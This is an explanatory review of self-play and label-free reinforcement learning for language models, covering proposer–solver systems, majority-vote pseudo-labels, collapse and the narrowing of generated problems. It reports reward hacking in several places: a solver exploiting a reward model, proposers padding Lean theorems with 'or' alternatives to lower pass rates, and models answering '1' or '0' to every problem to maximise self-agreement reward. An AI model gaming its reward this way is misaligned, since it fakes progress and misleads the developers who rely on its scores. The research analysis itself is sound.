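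The remedy was a quality score from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy checks each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the response answers the core of it. The solver receives this score on top of its usual reward. The proposer receives the average quality score V_Q as well, so its reward becomes

r = −V + V_Q

An unclear instruction now costs the proposer points. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

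The measured benefit was small. After self-play, the original model beat its earlier version in 40.1 per cent of comparisons without the quality score and 40.6 per cent with it. Because of ties, the original beats itself in only about a third. A model trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, beat the original in 40.9 per cent. Self-play then lowered this to 40.0 without the quality score and raised it to 43.1 with it. All these tests used a newer and more reliable reward model than the one the solver had exploited, so the results do not show how well the quality score would prevent the Python trick.

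### Self-Guided Self-Play

The longest of these experiments is reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so there was no doubt about whether an answer was right. The problems ranged from school to undergraduate level, and the researchers had filtered out those that were easy for existing provers or appeared to be false.

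Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on Lean. Separate copies act as the solver, the proposer and a third role called the Guide. One round works as follows:

1. For each target problem that the solver has not yet solved, the proposer writes a simpler problem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
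3. The Guide, which stays frozen, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems with a pass rate of one half or less.
5. The proposer trains on the product of a difficulty reward and the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward is again 1 − p. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The Guide's score is

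relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A problem might score 4 points for being directly useful, 2 for having a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions, for a total of 7. If complexity is 3 or 4, the total score and the proposer's reward are both zero.

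After 6.3 million attempts, the model trained with Self-Guided Self-Play had solved more of the targets than a model almost a hundred times its size solved with four attempts at each. The fitted ceiling on the share of targets solved was 7 per cent higher than for the best method without a proposer, which I'll call plain reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10 per cent of these, and although it had 8 million attempts, it made steady progress on them from the start.

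Bailey and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time.

Without the Guide, the proposer wrote far more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver solved fewer targets. More than 80 per cent of the new problems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. For one target about side lengths, the proposer wrote a convoluted string of alternatives, whereas with the Guide it wrote a version that assumed the lengths were in a certain order, which is a useful case of the full proof.

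A proposer can keep adding alternatives to a true statement without making it false, because "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true. Each addition gives the solver more to sort through, which can lower the pass rate and so raise the proposer's reward without introducing any new mathematics.

In the version without target problems, the proposer also had no Guide and wrote theorems on any subject. Many were difficult for the solver, but the solver did no better on the targets than under plain reinforcement learning. The version that kept the target problems but dropped the Guide did clearly better, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the proposer the problems the solver is trying to solve.

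The frozen proposer saw the targets but did not train. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem this proposer wrote, so fewer and fewer were hard enough to train on. As the hard problems ran out, the method became plain reinforcement learning. It still ended ahead of using plain reinforcement learning throughout, but behind the version with a trained proposer and no Guide.

Bailey and colleagues also tried training the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. CISPO made the solver's entropy collapse, so the proposer could find hardly any problems that earned a reward. The final result was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. They suggest that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty might make such methods usable.

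For the last 300 targets that the solver solved, more of the problems written for a target were suitable for training as its solution got closer. This could happen because training on those problems helped the solver solve the target. It could also happen if the solver were simply getting better at that area of mathematics, which would bring both the target and the related problems within reach.

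### How much does the Guide help?

Bailey and colleagues estimated each method's ceiling by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ)

C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the share that the curve approaches as C grows. C₀ and B set the curve's position and steepness. The fitted value of A was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, a difference of 1.6 points, or about 53 of the 3,323 problems.

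To test the fit, the researchers refitted the main run 100 times, each time with a random half of the data. The ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap of 1.6 is larger, but if each ceiling has an independent error of 1.1 points, the difference between them has an error of 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6, which is as large as the gap. Dropping the last 30 per cent of the data also lowered the main run's ceiling by 1.6 per cent. These figures don't include the variation that would come from repeating the training.

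The version with the Guide led throughout training, which is better evidence than the fitted ceilings. But a cumulative count of solved problems can never fall, so an early lead tends to last. The Guide's effect on what the proposer wrote is much clearer than its effect on how many targets the solver could eventually solve.

Even the first effect is partly due to the researchers, who developed the Guide's instructions during a long test run. They read the generated problems, identified flaws and told the Guide to mark them down. The final instructions explicitly penalize conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen model can enforce such a rule for 200 rounds, but not that it would recognize a new kind of bad problem without help. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest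 problems.

### Leaving the proposer untrained

If training teaches proposers to exploit their reward, one option is not to train them. The early systems gave mixed evidence on how much this hurts performance. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the overall average from 46.8 to 45.4. In R-Zero, using an untrained proposer lowered the mathematics average from 49.9 to 45.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 53.7 to 52.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

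Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, keep the proposer frozen and adapt the questions by selection. They start from the usual goal of a high difficulty reward r with a KL penalty for moving away from the original proposer. If π₀(x) is the probability that the original proposer writes question x, the ideal distribution has the form

q(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Instead of training a model to produce this distribution, they approximate it by rewriting questions:

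1. The frozen proposer writes 2,000 questions.
2. The solver answers each one several times, and the system scores its uncertainty much as R-Zero does.
3. The proposer rewrites each question into a structurally different one, which the solver also answers.
4. The new version replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. If its score is lower by d, it replaces the old one with probability exp(−d/β).
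5. After up to five rewrites per question, the solver trains on its own majority answers.

With β at 0.5, a rewrite that lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.4 would have a 45 per cent chance of acceptance. In one real case, the proposer turned a question about the remainder of a large power into one about the smallest power that leaves a given remainder. Answering the new question also requires proving that no smaller power works. The uncertainty score rose from 0 to 0.89.

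The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests after three rounds.

| Model | Before training | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | R-Zero | Frozen proposer with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

Even without rewriting, the frozen proposer nearly matched R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model and beat it on the smallest model. With rewriting, it beat R-Zero on all three models and took 52 to 61 per cent less time, though R-Zero was ahead after the first two rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. A frozen proposer can also be a model that the developer cannot train. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the questions, the same solver's average rose from 47.6 to 49.6.

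Freezing the proposer does not fix the reward. The formula for q describes what a perfectly trained proposer would write under the same penalty, so a perfect selection procedure would favour the date question just as strongly. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or badly posed tasks can cause high uncertainty. They found that rewriting raised the share of questions in the target difficulty range from 51 to 69 per cent, but they measured this with the same answers that had guided the selection.

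A frozen proposer's bad habits cannot build up, because each round starts again from the original model's questions, but those questions may run out, as they did in the Lean experiment. Rewriting may delay this by producing questions that the proposer would rarely write unprompted, though three rounds are too few to tell.

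## Why does a model that grades its own answers become confident and wrong?

R-Zero's solver trains on its own majority answers to generated questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, but they use existing mathematics problems without an answer key.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers works when the majority is right more often than a single answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 60 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are scattered. A vote over many answers will nearly always pick the right one, so training on the vote moves the model from 60 per cent towards 100. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

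### How the majority grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the size of the effect. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy has the same form as the ideal distribution of questions in Deng and colleagues' method. If π(y) is the current probability of response y and r(y) is its reward, it is

π*(y) = π(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for all others. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

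p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

and its new odds are

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. Suppose β is 1, and the model gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 35 per cent.

| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
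|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The right answer starts only five points behind, and after three steps the model hardly ever gives it.

A real update covers only part of a full step. He et al. prove that p still converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by at least a constant factor once it is small. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes some minimum progress towards the full step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier proposition with the same conclusion.

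The proof also assumes that the reference for the KL penalty is reset to the current model at every step. If the original model stayed as the reference, the best policy in the example would give the wrong answer only 64 per cent of the time. The choice of reference makes little difference in practice, because developers use much weaker penalties. He and colleagues tried a β of 0.005, at which e^(1/β) has 87 digits, so even a fixed reference would let the model become almost certain of the wrong answer. In their experiment, this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

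### When the assumptions break

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers in each vote. The majority answer never changed, but its share of the vote rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to at least 98.5 per cent within 50 steps.

Their ordinary runs used only eight answers per vote, and a vote that small often has a different winner from a larger one. In the example above, counting a tie as half a win, the right answer would beat the wrong one in about 44 per cent of eight-answer votes but only about 3 per cent of 1,024-answer votes.

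Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show how much the first few votes matter. Chance moves the lead back and forth while two answers are close, but once one is clearly ahead, the reward widens the gap. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Z > gap / noise)

where Z is a standard normal variable and the noise comes from the early votes. In one simulated question with ten options and eight answers per vote, the runner-up won 30 per cent of the runs.

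Hwang and colleagues then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions. They predicted beforehand which answer each question would settle on, and their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the results. They counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95 per cent. In the sets they kept training, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer. The experiments covered only single-letter answers and used no KL penalty, so the figures may not apply to long written solutions.

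Taking a majority vote over more answers reduces errors due to chance, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, it also makes the vote more likely to choose that answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 9 answers is right 27 per cent of the time, and a vote among 65 about 5 per cent. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error and points out that a model generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information.

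The majority answer can also change because all questions share the same network, so an update for one question affects the others. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that was most common at the start won on 68 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent when the questions did not share a network.

If every question kept its initial majority answer, the model's final accuracy would equal that of the original model's majority vote, which is usually higher than that of its single answers. The theorem therefore explains why the model becomes certain, but not why its overall accuracy falls below where it started. Accuracy can fall that far only if training replaces some correct majority answers with wrong ones.

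The second assumption fails only near the end. If a model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time, all eight answers in a vote will agree 92 per cent of the time, and a unanimous vote produces no update. Training almost stops, but by then the model is already nearly certain.

### The same answer to every problem

Shafayat and colleagues observed such a fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on its majority answers to three collections of problems. Its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about twice its starting level. On two of the collections, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers.

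The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained with the true answers kept improving. When accuracy fell, the self-agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

A model that always answers 1 always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report a similar case in which a smaller model gave the final answer 0 to every science problem. Few of these problems can have had 0 or 1 as their initial majority answer, so the theorem's first assumption must have failed for most of them.

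### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues tested whether a different reward or better settings would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO and tested it on three mathematics competitions. They compared five rewards that the model can calculate without an answer key:

- **Majority voting** rewards agreement with the most common answer.
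- **Self-certainty** rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform.
- **Token-level entropy** rewards low average entropy over the words of a response.
- **Trajectory-level entropy** rewards a high average log-probability for the words the model chose.
- **Probability** rewards a high probability for the response as a whole.

Training with majority voting initially matched or beat training with the true answers. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy on the competitions fell. He et al. found the same pattern with the other rewards, but the failures took three forms.

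With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually, and neither had collapsed by the end of one pass through the data. With the probability reward, responses kept getting shorter because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give less than 0.0001. Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They are averages, and a phrase that the model has already repeated several times is easy to predict, so more repetitions improve the average.

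He et al. also varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of answers per question and the number of updates per batch. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with 8. If random errors in the vote were the main cause, more answers should have helped. Even their most stable set-up collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

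In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward instead of a vote. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even though the model's default answer was wrong.

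Training can strengthen an error on one problem without spreading it to others. He et al. trained the model on six other problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. In these runs, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right.

### Why small datasets are safer

Training with majority voting is more stable on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on each of several sets, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. They suggest that the model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. In support, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the model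 trained on 32.

Shafayat and colleagues offer another explanation. On a small set of questions, the model's votes soon become unanimous and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's answers still disagree, and one easy way to make them agree is to give every question the same answer.

He and colleagues also chose 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. After 100 steps, all the pseudo-labels were wrong, but the model's scores on two unseen competitions had still improved, so the improvement can't have come from learning correct solutions to those problems. They mention research that attributes early gains partly to learning the right output format, which a model could do even with wrong labels.

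A model can become confident and wrong even on a small problem set. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a model whose answers became unanimous on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a set of 30 problems, while its accuracy fell to zero.

### Predicting later gains from the time of collapse

Rewards stay mostly correct for much longer in some models than in others. Among models trained on DAPO by majority vote, Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200. A related model that had also trained on worked solutions from a stronger model kept more than 80 per cent of its rewards correct throughout. Size did not help, since Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter version.

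He et al. use this difference to choose models for further training. Their Model Collapse Step is the first step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match those the true answers would give. They expect a model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness to collapse later and to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on the true answers. The timing of the collapse predicted this gain better than the usual measure, which compares a model's success in 256 attempts with its success in one. In a faster version of the test, the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. This version used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models in the ordinary way.

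These figures fall into two groups, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between three weak models and four stronger ones. The test also needs at least some true answers, because its definition compares the model's rewards with the true ones, although He and colleagues present it as needing no answer key.

### R-Zero's labels get worse

In R-Zero, the questions change too. Huang and colleagues checked its pseudo-labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79 per cent were correct in the first round but only 63 per cent in the third. The solver's test scores were still rising despite the drop in label quality.

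The proposer's reward probably contributes to this drop. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. A proposer that is rewarded more for harder questions therefore shifts the solver's training towards questions where its votes are least reliable. GPT-4o also makes mistakes on hard questions, so some of the apparent errors may be its own.

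The usual way of calculating updates makes this worse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation within a group gives extra weight to weak majorities. If a share f of the answers matches the pseudo-label, each matching answer has an advantage of

√((1 − f) / f)

R-Zero keeps a question for training only if three to seven of ten answers agree. If the answers split the same way during training, each answer that matches the most common one gets an advantage of 1.53 when three agree and 0.65 when seven do. The least certain labels therefore have the strongest effect per answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes withholding the positive reward unless the votes are concentrated on one answer and that answer is well ahead of the next.

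### When the model is the judge

A model can also read its answers and score them instead of counting votes. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and others introduced self-rewarding language models, which write several responses to an instruction, grade them, and train to prefer the ones with higher grades. This extends self-training to essays and advice, where two good responses rarely match word for word. But if the model's standard for a good response is wrong, the same error will probably affect both its writing and its grading.

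The risk should be smaller when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 15 from 4, 6 and 9 may take several attempts, but checking that 4 × 6 − 9 = 15 takes one calculation. They had a model solve these puzzles and judge its own solutions, and used its judgements as the reward.

Models trained this way did much better than models trained with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Judging accuracy fell at around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the solver exploiting the judge, but it then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent with either of two wordings of the judging prompt, while the base version improved with only one of them.

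He and colleagues class this as an external reward, like running a program. The rules of arithmetic are external, but the model applies them itself, and its judgements were often wrong. The experiment therefore supports self-judgement where checking is simple, but gives little reason to expect the same result for essays. Some later systems train the judge together with the solver.

### Is collapse inevitable?

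A vote among a model's own answers can't distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, and a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is "not an engineering problem but a fundamental limitation". They are right that the flaw in the reward is fundamental, but it doesn't follow that training will always end in collapse.

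Some of their results count against such a general conclusion. The model that had trained on worked solutions did not collapse during its run, and self-certainty stayed stable across different numbers of answers, though with little improvement. In another experiment, they trained two mathematics models by majority vote on a small set of competition problems. After training, the models' single answers were right 48.9 and 68.1 per cent of the time, while majority votes among 1,024 answers from the original models had been right 37.3 and 50.8 per cent of the time. If training had only made each model always give its initial majority answer, neither could have exceeded those earlier figures.

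Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse in two ways that need no answer key. One was to take all the pseudo-labels from the original model and keep them fixed. The labels then differ from problem to problem, so always answering 1 no longer earns the maximum reward. Training was stable, and the results were about as good as with changing labels. But in a run by He and colleagues that used fixed labels and made 1,024 updates from a single batch of answers, accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. That run also kept reusing old answers, which may explain the difference.

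The other way was to train only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities. The model did not collapse in three passes through them, and it did about as well as a model trained on all the problems with the true answers. Its reward soon reached about 0.9, so cheating could raise it only a little further. Shafayat and colleagues note that the model could still collapse with more training.

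Later methods change how the vote works. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines two stages of voting, without using labels or another model, and reports steadier training than majority voting and higher accuracy on eight benchmarks. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a method that checks whether answers agree across differently worded versions of a question, or takes its labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that such safeguards make the model less likely to confirm its errors, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

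Steadier training is weak evidence against He and colleagues' claim, because their best set-up lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed. In a shorter run, a method that only delays collapse would look the same as one that prevents it. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a much longer run, on a large and varied set of problems, in which accuracy held up without any labels.

Some apparent evidence that models can improve without labels comes from training that included them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, report a small mathematics model that improved in each of three rounds on difficult problems without answers. Its training also included 2,000 easier problems with true answers, so part of the reward still depended on being correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that true labels for a selected part of the data greatly reduced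 collapse, although the most successful selection rule used the true answers to choose which labels to request.

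## Why do generated problems become repetitive even when they look varied?

Even with a perfect answer key, a solver would stop improving if all its problems were versions of the same few exercises, and R-Zero drifts towards this. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 problems from R-Zero's fifth round of training data and had a stronger model group them by type. The three largest types made up 59.5 per cent of the sample. R-Zero's reward already includes a penalty for repetition, but the penalty compares wording, so it can miss problems of the same type that are worded differently.

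### How a proposer narrows

Even a small difference in reward can let one kind of problem take over. Suppose 5 per cent of a proposer's questions follow one template, and these earn 0.1 more on average than the proposer's other questions. Under the formula used for majority answers, with β at 0.1, each full step multiplies the template's odds by about 2.7. Its share passes half after three steps and reaches 89 per cent after five.

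The proposer can often keep using the same template as the solver improves. A template earns less reward once the solver has mastered it, but changing the numbers or adding a condition can make it difficult again, so the proposer never has to try a new kind of problem. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, contrast this with games, where a player can't keep challenging an improving opponent without improving too. Questions in ordinary language have no game rules to ensure that they are hard for a good reason, so the proposer can keep earning reward with a few templates that reliably make the solver's answers disagree.

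In one set of R-Zero runs, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. The estimated number of distinct question types then levelled off, while a standard measure of repeated wording hardly changed throughout. This suggests that a remedy introduced after the first round may come too late.

### Falling entropy in Absolute Zero

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy fell when they trained coding models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with Absolute Zero. Entropy stayed higher when they froze the smaller model's proposer and trained only the solver. They suggest that updating one model for two roles doubles the pressure on it. The comparison does not show that proposing narrows a model more than solving does, and when both roles were trained, the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's.

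They also tried a proposer reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half. It had little effect on entropy and lowered the final accuracy by 2 per cent.

Entropy in these experiments is an average over tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time, so it does not measure how many kinds of problem the model generates. A proposer that freely varies names and numbers can have high entropy even if every problem requires the same calculation. The problems still got harder despite low entropy. In a sample of 800 from different stages of training, the later ones had lower pass rates and longer answers.

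Chae and colleagues then measured pass@k, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, the second model leads by 40 per cent to 10 per cent. With 64 attempts, the first solves 99.9 per cent of the problems, while the second still solves 40 per cent.

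On coding and mathematics tests, the self-play models did better at small k and the untrained models did better at large k. This would be expected if training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. But the untrained models' lead at large k was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that self-play left the models unable to solve problems they could solve before.

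### Old problems in new words

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in R-Zero's repetition penalty, one of which is that it compares questions only within the current batch. A proposer that stops writing polynomial problems in one round can return to them two rounds later without being penalized for repeating the earlier ones.

The second is that it measures similarity with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. Consider three problems:

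- A theatre sells 50 tickets for £420. Stalls seats cost £10 and balcony seats £6. How many stalls seats did it sell?
- A florist uses 90 roses to make 20 bouquets, with six roses in a large bouquet and three in a small one. How many are large?
- A lorry carries 40 crates weighing 260 kilograms in all. Some weigh 8 kilograms and the rest 5. How many are the heavier kind?

They share few words, but one formula solves all of them:

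larger items = (total − smaller value × number of items) / (larger value − smaller value)

The answers are 30, 10 and 20. A solver that can do the first problem has little to learn from the other two. BLEU can also rate two problems as similar when their solutions differ. If the first problem asked for the average ticket price instead, most of its words would stay the same, but the solution would be a single division.

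R-Zero groups similar questions into clusters and sets each question's penalty to its cluster's share of the batch. In the fifth-round sample, clustering by BLEU split the largest problem type into 22 clusters. For a type that fills 44 per cent of a batch, each question's penalty would be 0.44 if the type formed one cluster, but only 0.02 if the questions were spread evenly over 22.

Li, He and colleagues found that as R-Zero trained, the penalty fell while repetition rose both within and between rounds. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because they instructed GPT-4o to count a shared technique as duplication and to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. The stock of earlier questions also grows every round, which makes a match more likely. But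 with their own method, R-Diverse, the share fell from 59 to 53 per cent even though its stock was growing too.

The same gap between wording and content appears when models respond to prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the language model Olmo 3. After the model was trained on worked reasoning and then went through further stages, its stories' score for variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but their score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept an average of 93 per cent of its variety of meaning across 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always narrow a model severely, although these versions were answering fixed prompts rather than writing their own.

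### Remembering earlier problems

R-Diverse replaces the comparison of wording with a comparison of solutions, and it keeps a memory of earlier rounds:

1. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it, with neutral names in place of tickets or roses.
2. A second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar programs get similar lists.
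3. The system compares the embedding with those of other questions in the batch and of all the usable questions from earlier rounds.
4. The proposer loses reward for similarity to either group.
5. The solver trains on a mixture that includes 30 per cent old questions, so that it does not forget them as the new ones change.

The penalty for similarity to earlier rounds is

½ max(0, s − 0.5) + ½ max(0, m − 0.25)

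where s is the similarity to the closest old question and m the average similarity to all of them. If s is 0.9 and m is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half of the highest possible difficulty reward in this system. The first term discourages copies of a particular question, and the second discourages questions from a crowded area of the subject.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse improved in every round and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 when the memory was removed, along with the old questions in the solver's training. It reached 50.5 when the memory was kept but similarity was measured by wording.

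*OCNR* (2026) also uses a memory, but to check whether a problem is new to the solver, since a highly varied batch can still contain nothing the solver hasn't seen. A detector learns to use the solver's internal representations to recognize problems the solver has already trained on. It is a one-class detector, meaning that it learns only from examples of familiar problems. The proposer loses reward when the detector recognizes a question.

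### Covering the subject

A memory discourages old problems without indicating which ones are missing. Mishra's method, Prism, starts with a map of the subject. It embeds about 12,500 competition problems and sorts them into 128 clusters, which then stay fixed. The proposer's reward for a question is

difficulty reward × (1 + 5e^(−n/a))

where n is a running count of the questions in its cluster and a is the average count over all clusters. The multiplier is 6 for a cluster with no questions so far, 2.8 for one with the average number, and 1.03 for one with five times the average. Because the two parts are multiplied, a question from a rare cluster earns nothing if its difficulty is unsuitable. This resembles the archives used for training environments, which also keep suitable tasks from many different categories.

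The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the 128 clusters. R-Zero's fell into only 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about whether one polynomial divides another. Prism's questions fell into 107 clusters.

After four rounds, Prism averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra tested the parts of the method on 500 problems, where the coverage reward raised accuracy from 79.6 to 80.5 per cent. Also starting each new proposer from the latest solver raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent, but doing so without the coverage reward lowered it from 79.6 to 79.1. These differences in accuracy are small, since a score of 80 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

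### Forbidding words

Dineen and colleagues' method, vocabulary dropout, restricts the words the proposer can use instead of comparing problems. For each batch, it randomly picks 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and sets their probability to zero, so the proposer can't use them. It exempts the tokens the system needs to recognize a question and its answer. The proposer often can't reuse a template that depends on certain words, and it can't learn a fixed set of substitutes because the blocked tokens change with each batch.

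This gives the proposer no similarity score to exploit. But it may change only the wording, since a proposer that can't write "roses" can write "tulips". To check for this, Dineen and colleagues used the Vendi score, an estimate of the number of distinct question types. For n questions it is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the questions, divided by n. If the questions form four equal groups, identical within each group and completely unlike the others, the score is 4. Over five rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary R-Zero's questions scored 42 and those written with a quarter of the vocabulary missing scored 57.

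The larger model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 39.4 to 43.8 when a quarter of the vocabulary was missing. A 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 38.3 to 36.5 under the same restriction, but reached 39.3 when only 15 per cent was missing. Dineen and colleagues think a smaller model is less able to work around the gaps.

Each setting was run three times. If errors on the six tests are independent, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the 4.4-point gain and about 0.7 for the smaller model's 1.0-point gain. The first gain is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, and the second is weak evidence. The main results for R-Diverse and Prism are single numbers without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of their gains came from chance.

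### The methods on the same tests

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The same untrained 4-billion-parameter model averages 42.6 on seven mathematics tests in the R-Diverse paper and 46.2 in *Questioning the Questions*. In the second paper, Li, Huang and colleagues compared their own method, R-Quest, with several others that they reran under the same conditions. The table gives each method's best average over five rounds.

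| Method | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse led R-Zero by 3.5 points on the first model in its own paper, but by only 0.7 here. OCNR led by 0.5 points on the first model and fell slightly behind on the second. However, comparing each method's best round hides any later decline, which R-Diverse and OCNR were designed to prevent.

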